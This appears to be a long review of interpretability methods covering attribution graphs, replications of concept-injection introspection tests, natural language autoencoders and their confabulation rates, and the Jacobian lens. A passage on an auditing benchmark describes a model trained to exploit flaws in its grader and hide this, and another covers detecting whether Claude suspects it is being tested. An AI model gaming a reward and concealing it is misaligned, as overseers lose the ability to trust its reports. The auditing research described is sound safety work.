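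Li used five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each pair from neighbouring layers of a model. Removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Li measured the graph's error relative to the size of the true change, so predicting no change scores 1. On one pair, the standard graph had a median error of 0.739. A corrected graph, which applies the predicted changes to every score and then picks the top $k$ again, had a median error of 0.121. On the other four pairs, the standard graph's errors ranged from 0.774 to 0.803 and the corrected graph's from 0.032 to 0.128.

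The corrected graph was nevertheless worse at predicting the model's output. Li tested this on one pair, using sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. The mean error was 0.285 for the corrected graph and 0.146 for the standard one, while predicting no change gave 0.237. The features that switch on and off add up to a bigger change than the change in the model's activation. In the real model, a change in the part the SAE fails to reconstruct cancels the excess, but the test held that part fixed.

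These figures don't measure error rates for the graphs most visitors make. Four of the five pairs came from Pythia models with 70 million parameters and the fifth from one with 160 million, while Gemma 2 2B has about two billion. Li also studied SAEs, while Neuronpedia's graphs use transcoders.

The activation rule also matters. With ReLU, a feature grows gradually from zero, and the standard graph's error was only 0.075 on the one ReLU pair that Li tested. The Qwen3-4B transcoders use ReLU. The Gemma ones use JumpReLU, which switches a feature on abruptly at a threshold, and Li didn't measure that case. The error was also smaller for small interventions. Reducing a feature by a tenth changed the active set in 19% to 25% of cases on the TopK pairs, and the standard graph's error was at most 0.02.

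### What outsiders did with the graphs

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, published a study called *The Circuits Research Landscape*. In its opening section, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe the graphs as a source of hypotheses to test in later experiments. Several groups had independently rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings, although the mechanisms they found in small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku.

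The joint study also compared many kinds of transcoder and found that one that imitates the model better doesn't always produce a better graph. Training one GPT-2 transcoder further to bring the substitute's predictions closer to the model's cut the mismatch from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Many graphs had too many error nodes to trace the important paths.

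Even a graph with no errors is an "execution trace" of one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a kind of trigonometry. Graphs of addition instead contain separate features for particular combinations of digits, so someone who saw only the graphs would probably conclude that the model uses a lookup table.

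Outside developers have addressed some of these gaps. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes an OpenMOSS extension, available on Neuronpedia for Qwen3-1.7B, that adds nodes for attention and estimates why attention moves information between two words. It also features a tool by Michael Kenney, whose background is in the physical sciences, that searches graphs for recurring patterns of links. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training cross-layer transcoders, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that also takes images.

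Few misreadings by users are documented, and nobody appears to have counted them. The clearest case is an overgeneralisation in *Micro-experiment*, a forum post about gender in Gemma 2 2B. *Micro-experiment* compares graphs for "John was a young" and "Mary was a young". Gender-related features supplied 73.8% of the measured push towards "woman" but only 28.8% of the push towards "man". Slightly suppressing the female features changed "woman" to "man", while suppressing the male features much more strongly never produced a female noun. The post takes this to suggest that "maleness is the default for humans in Gemma-2-2B".

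Two names are too few to establish a default, and neither prompt leaves the person's gender open. The percentages also exclude error nodes and weak links. But the author called the work a small informal experiment, asked for better metrics and tested the graph by steering. The author later added the result of a quick check in other languages, which suggested a female default in Spanish. Commenters corrected the author's grammar and objected that the German and French test sentences gave away the gender, but none of them questioned the percentages from the graphs.

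A more formal project has a similar problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Analogical Reasoning in Gemma-2-2B* (Alagbe, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) compared five Neuronpedia graphs and identified a "shared analogical reasoning circuit" of 180 features active on all five prompts. But all the prompts had the form "Paris is to France as Berlin is to", so features that merely respond to "is to" or "as" would also be active on all five. Shared activity is a good reason to investigate these features, but showing that they carry out analogical reasoning would require at least a comparison with prompts that use the same words without an analogy.

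### Having language models annotate graphs

Generating an attribution graph takes a few seconds to a couple of minutes for the Qwen models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), but grouping and naming the graph's features can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini for this work. The model described each feature from five example texts and the words the feature promotes or suppresses, sorted the descriptions into groups called supernodes, and then merged or dropped some of the groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a dense one.

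GPT-5 mini found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in the graphs for 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. It missed the relevant features in two of the other graphs, and the third had none after pruning. However, GPT-5 mini was also given the prompt and Gemma's top three predictions, so it could have inferred "Texas" from "Dallas" and "Austin" and then looked for matching features.

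Switching off the features the method chose made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely. But the researchers wrote every question to have an intermediate step, so the 97% measures how often the method finds an expected step, not how often it would report a step the model didn't use.

Patel and colleagues also compared GPT-5 mini's groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs. Another model read a description of a group and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded 66.6% of the time with the human groups and 80.8% with groups that GPT-5 mini had made from the 50 most influential features. When the model instead had to recognise texts that activate a group, the scores were almost identical, at 81.8% and 81.7%.

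The first result doesn't mean GPT-5 mini understood the graphs better. The test gives higher scores to groups whose members have similar descriptions, while people sometimes group features by their role in the prompt. In a graph about an acronym, for example, Ameisen and colleagues grouped three features for the word "digital" because only its first letter mattered there. GPT-5 mini's labels for arithmetic were also too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about.

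Two other methods rely less on descriptions. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of related test prompts, and *ADAG* (2026) groups them by which words influence them and which outputs they influence.

Automation also lets people search for interesting graphs without a question in mind. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a second model pick out ten, and judged two of those interesting. One prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork" and then "of the Flathead River". Features about rivers were already active before "Fork", although the prompt doesn't mention water. Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead, but the features may have been active simply because a road following "the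 North" resembles other texts about rivers. Suppressing the river features and checking whether the model still names a river would help decide between these explanations.

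## Independent tests of whether models notice injected thoughts

Researchers usually steer a model to see what a feature does to its output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic steered nine Claude models to test whether they can tell that someone has altered their internal state. The models' weights are private, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment on them. Several people tried it on open-weight models instead, with conflicting results.

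### Concept injection

The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. On an injection trial, software steers the model by adding a concept's direction at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer. To get the direction for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words.

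If the model answers "bread", that proves little, because steering towards bread makes a model talk about bread anyway. Lindsey therefore requires a model's description of its own state to meet four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** The description is true.
- **Grounding.** It depends causally on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description.
- **Internality.** The model did not work out its state by reading its own earlier output.
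- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registered something about the state, such as the presence of an unexpected thought, before or while describing it. A push towards the word "bread" that comes straight out as "bread" does not count.

A transcript can't show all of this directly, so the scoring used simpler conditions. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, answered yes, named the right concept, and claimed the detection before mentioning the concept. With 50 concepts, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to detect one.

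Lindsey acknowledged that the experiments don't directly demonstrate the fourth criterion and called the ability highly unreliable. But the abstract concludes that "current language models possess some functional introspective awareness", although the study tested only Claude models.

### No successes in 400 trials on Llama

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a 2026 LessWrong post by an independent researcher, tested whether the result extends to other large models. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct was the closest match to Claude Opus that the author could download, although Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of Opus.

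The author injected two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at layer 84 of 126, about as deep as Lindsey's best layer. The experiment used five injection strengths (5, 10, 12, 15 and 18) and two versions of the prompt, with 20 trials for each combination, or 400 in total. Another 80 trials had no injection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies against the four scoring conditions.

None of the 400 replies met all four criteria, and the model never claimed a detection in the 80 control trials. At low strengths, the replies were coherent but the concept didn't appear in them. At high strengths, the model reliably named the concept but wrote nonsense. The change happened at a strength of about 11 for "all caps" and at a lower strength for "love". The author then tried more strengths around that point, and layers 70, 90 and 100, but still had no successes.

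The post gives several reasons why the result might be wrong. To fit the model on rented hardware, the author ran a version with its numbers rounded to eight bits, which might disturb the directions inside the model. The injection software, vllm-lens, probably differed from Anthropic's. The budget allowed tests of only two concepts, and, for unknown reasons, Llama may have trouble noticing those two. Llama might also register an injection internally without reporting it.

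Despite these doubts, the author wrote that the result "does falsify" the idea that large models in general can introspect after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The author's "weakly held conclusion" was that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training.

### What 0 of 400 rules out

If all 400 trials were independent and each succeeded with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no successes would be $(1-p)^{400}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

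$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/400} \approx 0.7\%$$

This calculation rules out a rate of 20%, but the 20 trials in each combination used the same concept, strength and prompt, and differed only in the random choice of words. If the combination largely determines the outcome, 20 repeats provide little more information than one.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation $\rho$ between trials in the same group. For groups of 20, the 400 trials are equivalent to about $400/(1 + 19\rho)$ independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$ that is 38 trials, and the limit rises to 7.6%. The table gives the limit under other assumptions.

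| What counts as one independent test | Number of tests | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each trial | 400 | 0.7% |
| Each trial at strengths 5 and 10 | 160 | 1.9% |
| Each combination of concept, strength and prompt | 20 | 13.9% |
| Each concept | 2 | 77.6% |

The second row leaves out strengths 12, 15 and 18, which were above the changeover for both concepts. Replies at those strengths were mostly nonsense and had little chance of passing.

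The last row is the most worrying. A 20% success rate could mean that every concept works one time in five, or that a fifth of the concepts work every time. In the second case, there is a 64% chance that two randomly chosen concepts would both fail, however many times the researcher tested them. The author didn't choose at random, since "all caps" is the opening demonstration in Lindsey's paper. But neither concept is among the 50 words used to measure the 20% rate, and a concept that works on Claude may not work on Llama.

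These limits apply only to the layers and strengths the author tested, which did not include layer 30.

### The same model at earlier layers

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), at the University of Texas at Austin, had already tried layer 30 in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They tested the same Llama model and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B with 821 concepts. Their Llama runs covered eight layers from 20 to 90. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across layers, counting only coherent replies.

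| | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to detect an injected thought | 4.3% (layer 70) to 31.7% (layer 30) | 3.6% (layer 80) to 53.9% (layer 30) |
| Also named the concept correctly | 0.7% (layer 80) to 12.9% (layer 30) | 1.3% (layer 80) to 13.9% (layer 70) |
| Claimed a detection without an injection | 0 of 50 | 0 of 30 |

Llama performed best about a quarter of the way through the model, far from the layers that the LessWrong author copied from the Claude experiment. At layer 80, the closest to layer 84, it named the concept in 0.7% of coherent replies. If the LessWrong trials were independent and had that success rate, they would produce 2.8 successes on average, and none about 6% of the time. The true expectation is lower, because many replies there were incoherent. Lederman and Mahowald's scoring was also more lenient, since it accepted related words and didn't require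 the detection to come first. The null result is therefore roughly the result to expect from their findings for that part of the model.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. When Qwen reported a detection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. They also point out that wrong guesses were unrelated in meaning to the injected concept. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the grader's instructions were to count related guesses as correct, so only unrelated ones could be marked wrong.

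In a better test, the injection stopped before Qwen began its answer. Qwen claimed to detect an injection about as often as before, but at layers 50 and above it mentioned the right concept much less often. So some of the correct names in the main experiment probably came from ordinary steering during the answer. Qwen also tended to give wrong names about 12 words into a reply and correct ones later, as would happen if steering took time to overcome a default guess.

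It is less clear whether the claims of detection are introspection. In one control, researchers injected a thought into the model and asked whether someone had injected a thought into a different model, whose conversation it had read. At many layers, it said yes about as often as it did when asked about itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. At one of the better settings, Qwen also said in 29% of coherent replies that it could feel hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a bias towards "yes" explains only some of the claims of detection.

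An earlier version of the paper treated the gap between a model's rates on questions about itself and on questions about another model as evidence that it had direct access to its internal states. Lederman and Mahowald later found that longer questions about the model itself produced rates as low as the questions about another model. They concluded that prompt length might explain the gap and withdrew the claim.

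### A general push towards "yes"

The physicist Victor Godet had warned about this bias in *Introspection or confusion* (2025), a test on Mistral 22B and smaller open models. Instead of counting answers, he measured how strongly the model favoured one answer over the other:

$$b = \text{logit}(\text{yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{no})$$

The model answers no when $b$ is negative. As Godet increased the injection strength, $b$ rose similarly for the introspection question and for a control question whose answer should always be no. He concluded that steering confuses the model and moves any firm answer towards uncertainty.

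This can look like introspection if a researcher only counts answers. Suppose $b$ starts at −3 for the introspection question and −8 for a control question. An injection that adds 4 to both changes the first answer to yes but leaves the second at no. Lindsey counted affirmative answers in the controls, so they could have missed such a shift. Godet said his experiments had no bearing on larger models, but he argued that anyone testing those models should also publish the continuous measure.

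A blogger known as vgel did look at the probabilities. In the experiment that vgel, in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, describes, the injection covered only the first part of the conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and stopped before the question. The model therefore had to rely on traces that the injection left in its stored activations. The model answered no, but the probability of "yes" rose slightly. It rose much further when the prompt included a text explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states. These are the figures for the concept "cat", with the change in $b$ worked out from them:

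| Question | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Change in $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected thought? | 0.150% | 0.522% | +1.3 |
| Injected thought? (with explanatory text) | 0.757% | 53.125% | +5.0 |
| Control questions (with explanatory text) | 0.001% | 0.005% | about +1.6 |

vgel reported no significant shift on the control questions, and in probabilities there is almost none. But $b$ moved by about 1.6, more than it did for the introspection question without the explanatory text. Godet's objection could therefore account for the whole of the first row. It can't account for the second, because adding 1.6 to $b$ would raise "yes" from 0.757% to about 4%, not 53%. The control figures are rounded averages, but rounding could not close a gap that large.

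*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) extended vgel's experiment to nine concepts. With the explanatory text, injecting a concept raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Without the text, injection raised the probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

They also found reasons for caution. Injection raised "yes" answers by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, it raised these answers more than "yes" answers to the introspection questions. The explanatory text raised accuracy from about 55% to 88.6% in Qwen2.5-72B, where guessing gives 50%, but reduced it from 75.2% to 37.9% in Llama-3.3-70B.

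Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' best evidence against a general bias towards "yes" is that the model could often pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, whose order changed between trials. Such a bias can't select the right number from a list. The model's predictions carried up to 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. It identified "programming" 99.9% of the time under the best prompt but never identified "cats" or "bread". The researchers accept, though, that the injected concept may persist in the stored activations and influence the choice without the model representing it as something that happened to its own state.

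Another LessWrong post, *Introspection or entropy?* (2026), reached a more negative conclusion after testing 14 open models. Each test injected one concept and asked the model about either that concept or an unrelated one. No model answered yes significantly more often when the two matched. In a reply, vgel objected that the injection stayed on while the model answered, which adds noise and makes it impossible to tell recognition from steering. The steering objection applies equally to Lindsey's main experiment.

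The same post compared introspection questions with factual ones and found that the average difference in how far $b$ moved was close to zero, at 0.013. But the difference varied widely between models, from +4.14 for Qwen-1.7B to −2.83 for Qwen-32B, so the average is a poor guide to any particular open model.

### Asking where the injection was

A bias towards "yes" doesn't help a model answer a question that isn't yes-or-no. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama-3.1-8B which one. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified the stronger of two injections 83% of the time. When the same model was asked whether a concept had been injected at all, a general shift towards "yes" explained all of its apparent success.

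Godet ran a similar test with five sentences and wrote that the results had "updated me quite a bit" towards thinking that small models can introspect. The test rules out the bias he had originally described. But an injection may make a sentence look odd to the model, as a spelling mistake would, and the model could then choose that sentence without representing anything about its own state. Godet agreed in a comment that an injected sentence might stand out. He still counted this as introspection, but it is not enough to meet Lindsey's fourth criterion.

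### A correction and a false negative

Much of the disagreement comes from what each test counts as success:

| Test | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | A coherent reply that claims detection, then names the concept | About 20% at the best setting |
| *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* | The same | 0 of 400 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | A claim of detection among coherent replies | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on the layer |
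| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | A higher probability of "yes" | 0.2% to 0.3%, or 0.8% to 39.9% with the explanatory text |
| Hahami and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Choosing the right sentence out of ten | Up to 88% |

Trials that fail the strictest test, which counts only the model's replies, can still pass a looser one that looks at its middle layers. When Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to trials in which the model had denied any injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. The ratio then fell in the last layers. The lens leaves out what the remaining layers do, so this signal isn't proof that the model "knew" the answer and withheld it.

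Lindsey's abstract refers to "current language models". The Llama post corrected that generalisation by showing that someone who copies the prompt, the scoring and the approximate depth to a very large open model may not reproduce the result. Its author also published the code, the judged replies and a list of doubts, so others could see how narrow the test was.

However, the result is probably a false negative for Llama. Lederman and Mahowald got the same model to report injected thoughts and sometimes name them, mostly at layers the post didn't test. The post cites their paper for the finding that models detect an anomaly without identifying it, but doesn't mention that one of those models was Llama-3.1-405B. The post tested only two concepts at four late layers, which is too little to justify the word "falsify". The trials give even less support to the suggestion that Anthropic's post-training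 explains the difference, because the choice of layer, the rounding of the weights or the concepts could also explain it.

It would also be wrong to say that Llama has passed Lindsey's test, because Lederman and Mahowald didn't apply the strict scoring, and their own controls leave it unclear how many of Llama's claims were introspection. Someone could settle whether Llama passes the strict scoring by applying it at layer 30 with the original 50 words. Outsiders can't settle the matching question about Claude. *Introspection or entropy?* proposed general confusion as an explanation, and the Llama post's author replied that the decisive experiment would be to run the mismatched-concept test on Claude, "but only someone at Anthropic could run it".

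## A tool that describes activations in prose

The injected-thought experiments relied on a model to describe its own altered state. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead uses a separately trained copy of the model to turn a single activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Anthropic released the method on 7 May 2026, along with trained NLAs for four open-weight models. Neuronpedia hosts two of them, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, on a page where anyone can chat with the model, pick a word and read a description of the activation at that word.

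### From an activation to text and back

As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), an NLA consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation $h$ in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a description, $z$. The *reconstructor* reads only $z$ and tries to rebuild the activation. Its attempt is $\hat{h}(z)$, and the verbalizer's reward is

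$$r = -\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

so a description that leads to a closer match earns more. Researchers report the quality of the match as a score on which always guessing the average activation gives 0 and a perfect copy gives 1. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

At first, copies of the model write nonsense because they have never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model was "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained both copies on these guesses before the main training, then penalized the verbalizer for drifting far from that style. The descriptions get their confident tone from Claude's guesses, and the reward doesn't measure whether a sentence is true.

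### Why a false sentence can earn a reward

Suppose a text mentions King Sejong, and its activation has two entries, 0.8 for Korean history and 0.6 for a king's name (the numbers are invented). From the description "Korean history", the reconstructor predicts (1, 0), for a squared error of 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. If the description also falsely claims that the text mentions King Jungjong, the prediction becomes (0.6, 0.8) and the error falls to 0.08. The false claim therefore raises the reward, and naming the right king instead could reduce the error by at most another 0.08.

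Claims about what an activation is *for* are even less constrained. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description with two claims: that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim already gives the reconstructor everything it needs, deleting the second leaves the score unchanged. Replacing the second with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only if the new words change the rebuilt activation. This argument shows that the score can miss a false purpose, but not how often real descriptions get the purpose wrong.

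Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how well an NLA can reconstruct activations when its descriptions are false. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one from Claude's ordinary guesses and one from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. Their reconstruction scores were almost the same, 0.70 and 0.68, but a judge model rated 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. A reader therefore can't use a score cut-off, such as agairola's 0.85, to decide whether to believe a description.

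The model in that experiment was small, and even Claude's false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be most of what the reconstructor needs. In another run, Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to each of Claude's guesses, and training removed the sentence in fewer than 100 steps. Descriptions have a length limit, and a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information. Training therefore removes sentences that don't help the reconstructor, but false sentences can help it.

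### How often the descriptions are wrong

Researchers call an invented detail of this kind a confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check what the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 claimed about the text. According to the rates Zhang and Turner cite, 64% of claims about the general theme held up, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. The false claims were usually related to the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

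Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for ways to tell true claims from false ones. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The researchers therefore recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur. These tests covered only claims about the text. Nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about the model's reasoning, which interest visitors most.

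Lek, Xia and colleagues independently tested the four released NLAs in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026). A judge model compared each claim in a description with the text up to the chosen word. In a separate test, the judge had only the description and picked the text's real continuation from ten options.

| NLA | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support | Share of the description they take up | Continuation picked correctly |
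|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B (on Neuronpedia) | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (on Neuronpedia) | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

One example shows how both results can be true. The text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was about somebody's real name but contained three different names, all invented. That is enough to recognise the right continuation, but not to learn the name.

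The first column probably overstates how often the descriptions misrepresent the model, because a claim with no support in the text may still reflect something the model was predicting. But the column is a fair guide to what happens if a visitor takes the descriptions literally.

More training hasn't reduced false claims. Their rate stayed roughly flat for the Claude models, and Lek and colleagues saw unsupported claims increase as reconstruction improved in three smaller open models. They then tried rewarding descriptions for narrowing down the possible activations, even when this didn't improve the single best guess. For Gemma 3 12B, this lowered the share of unsupported claims from 77.8% to 60.8%. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, instead rewarded claims that a judge could verify. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions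 vague, so they limited it to a short final phase, which made the claims more accurate with only a small increase in vagueness.

### Evidence that the descriptions are useful

An NLA could produce a plausible description by paraphrasing the text near the chosen word. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found this problem in activation oracles, a related tool that answers questions about activations. Models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it provide a better test, because the word isn't in the text to copy. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested twelve such models, and the descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the word for most of their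 models by describing how the activations differed from those of the original model.

Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions can also contain information a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or a book's period. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text.

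Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main examples by other methods. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet, the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and changing related words to match. They then reconstructed an activation from each version and steered the model with the difference between the two. About half the time, the model switched to the new rhyme. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian repeatedly, long before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

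These checks support the particular findings, but the researchers may not have needed an NLA to think of them. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described four of the paper's case studies to two older Claude models without revealing the causes. In every case, the models' first three guesses included the right cause at least 60% of the time.

The auditing benchmark was a harder test. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this. An AI agent then had to discover the motive. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement, reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and under 3% with other tools. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer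 never mentioned the grading system. When agents could search the documents that had taught the model about the flaws, with the later training data excluded, the NLA did not improve their results.

Planted secrets may be unusually easy to find, because they put something in the activations that has no connection to the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues tested the released Gemma 3 27B NLA on behaviour that nobody had planted. They gave an AI reader a conversation in which Gemma did something unexpected, and asked whether a change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. They had already run the changed prompts, so they knew the answers. The score is the chance that the reader rates a true prediction above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

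| AI reader | Conversation only | With NLA descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.654 |

In an earlier run, Gemma looked up a Twitch streamer called xqc, whom the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The AI reader leaned towards the right answer when it had only the conversation. But the NLA descriptions were about giving examples of famous streamers, and they led the reader to conclude that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference.

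This misreading is documented, although a machine made it. The descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. They explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the changes that affected Gemma's behaviour. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) reached a similar conclusion about maths problems that models solve without writing out the steps. On whether open-weight NLAs reveal the hidden reasoning, they answered "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

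### What visitors were told

Anthropic subtitled its announcement "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The first paragraph says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts", and the third introduces a method that "does speak for itself". The warning that explanations "can be wrong" comes near the end, after the results, under the heading "The future of NLAs". It is a good warning, with an example of an invented quotation and advice to read for themes, but it says false claims about the text happen "sometimes", although about 70% of claims about named entities failed the paper's own check.

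Neuronpedia's blog put the warning much earlier. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, told readers they could "read a model's internal thoughts in plain English", then gave confabulation its own section before describing any of the new features. The demo page, Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), invites visitors to "analyze the model's thoughts". A line directly below the description panel warns of "unexpected or incorrect explanations" and links to the limitations. None of the three warnings includes an error rate.

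No published study appears to have tested how lay readers interpret NLA descriptions, so any comparison with other displays is inference. The logit lens produces a ranked list of words, and readers have to work out how the words are related. An NLA produces whole sentences, which may include a claim about what the model plans or suspects, and a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. Readers are therefore probably more likely to over-trust a paragraph than a list. Some participants in the fake-review study preferred sentences to highlighted words, which is consistent with this, although they were judging explanations of a classifier.

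An advantage of prose is that any reader can notice a quotation that isn't in the conversation, while few people can spot an error in a list of logits. Checking whether a claim recurs takes more work, since a visitor has to read the descriptions for several neighbouring words.

### Claims that went beyond the paper

Anthropic's announcement overstated one of the paper's results, and a blog post repeated the overclaim. To measure whether Claude suspected that it was taking a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 random positions in each response and flagged the response if *any* of the 50 mentioned a test. They warned that the resulting percentages can be used to compare conditions but not to estimate how often the model believes it is in a test. The announcement nevertheless presents the 26% figure for a coding benchmark as the share of problems on which Claude knows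 that it is taking a test. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* repeated the figure and concluded that Claude "is thinking it is being tested" more often than it reveals.

A simple calculation shows why the 26% isn't a rate of belief. If flags fell at random, with the same probability $p$ at every position, the share of flagged responses would be

$$1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

If 0.6% of the descriptions mention a test, someone who reads the descriptions at 50 positions has a 26% chance of finding at least one mention. Reading 100 positions would raise that chance to 45% without any change in the model.

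The announcement gives a rate below 1% in ordinary use, and this comparison is better evidence that the NLA picks up some difference. The measure also moved as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model towards and away from suspicion. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to these changes in the same way, so the responses don't establish a belief.

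Šekrst and Geld also traced press coverage. The news site GIGAZINE said NLAs convert AI models' thoughts into language, and 36Kr said they reveal the models' actual thoughts. Šekrst and Geld blame the announcement for this framing and call the NLA paper careful. That assessment is slightly too favorable, because the paper's abstract also attributes beliefs to the model when it refers to cases where "Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated".

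Their correction appeared in October, five months after the release. Lek and colleagues had published their error rates in September. The blog post, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, also became more cautious. The early version captioned an illustration as Claude's "internal state being read directly", although it also criticized the announcement for leaving out problems disclosed in the paper. A later version describes the steering results as evidence "in specific examples rather than a complete reading of model thought".

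## The Jacobian lens and the headlines about consciousness

On 6 July 2026, two months after releasing natural language autoencoders, Anthropic published a simpler way to read activations, called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Like the logit lens, it produces a ranked list of words for each activation, and it needs no second model to write descriptions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to argue that language models contain something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information conscious in people.

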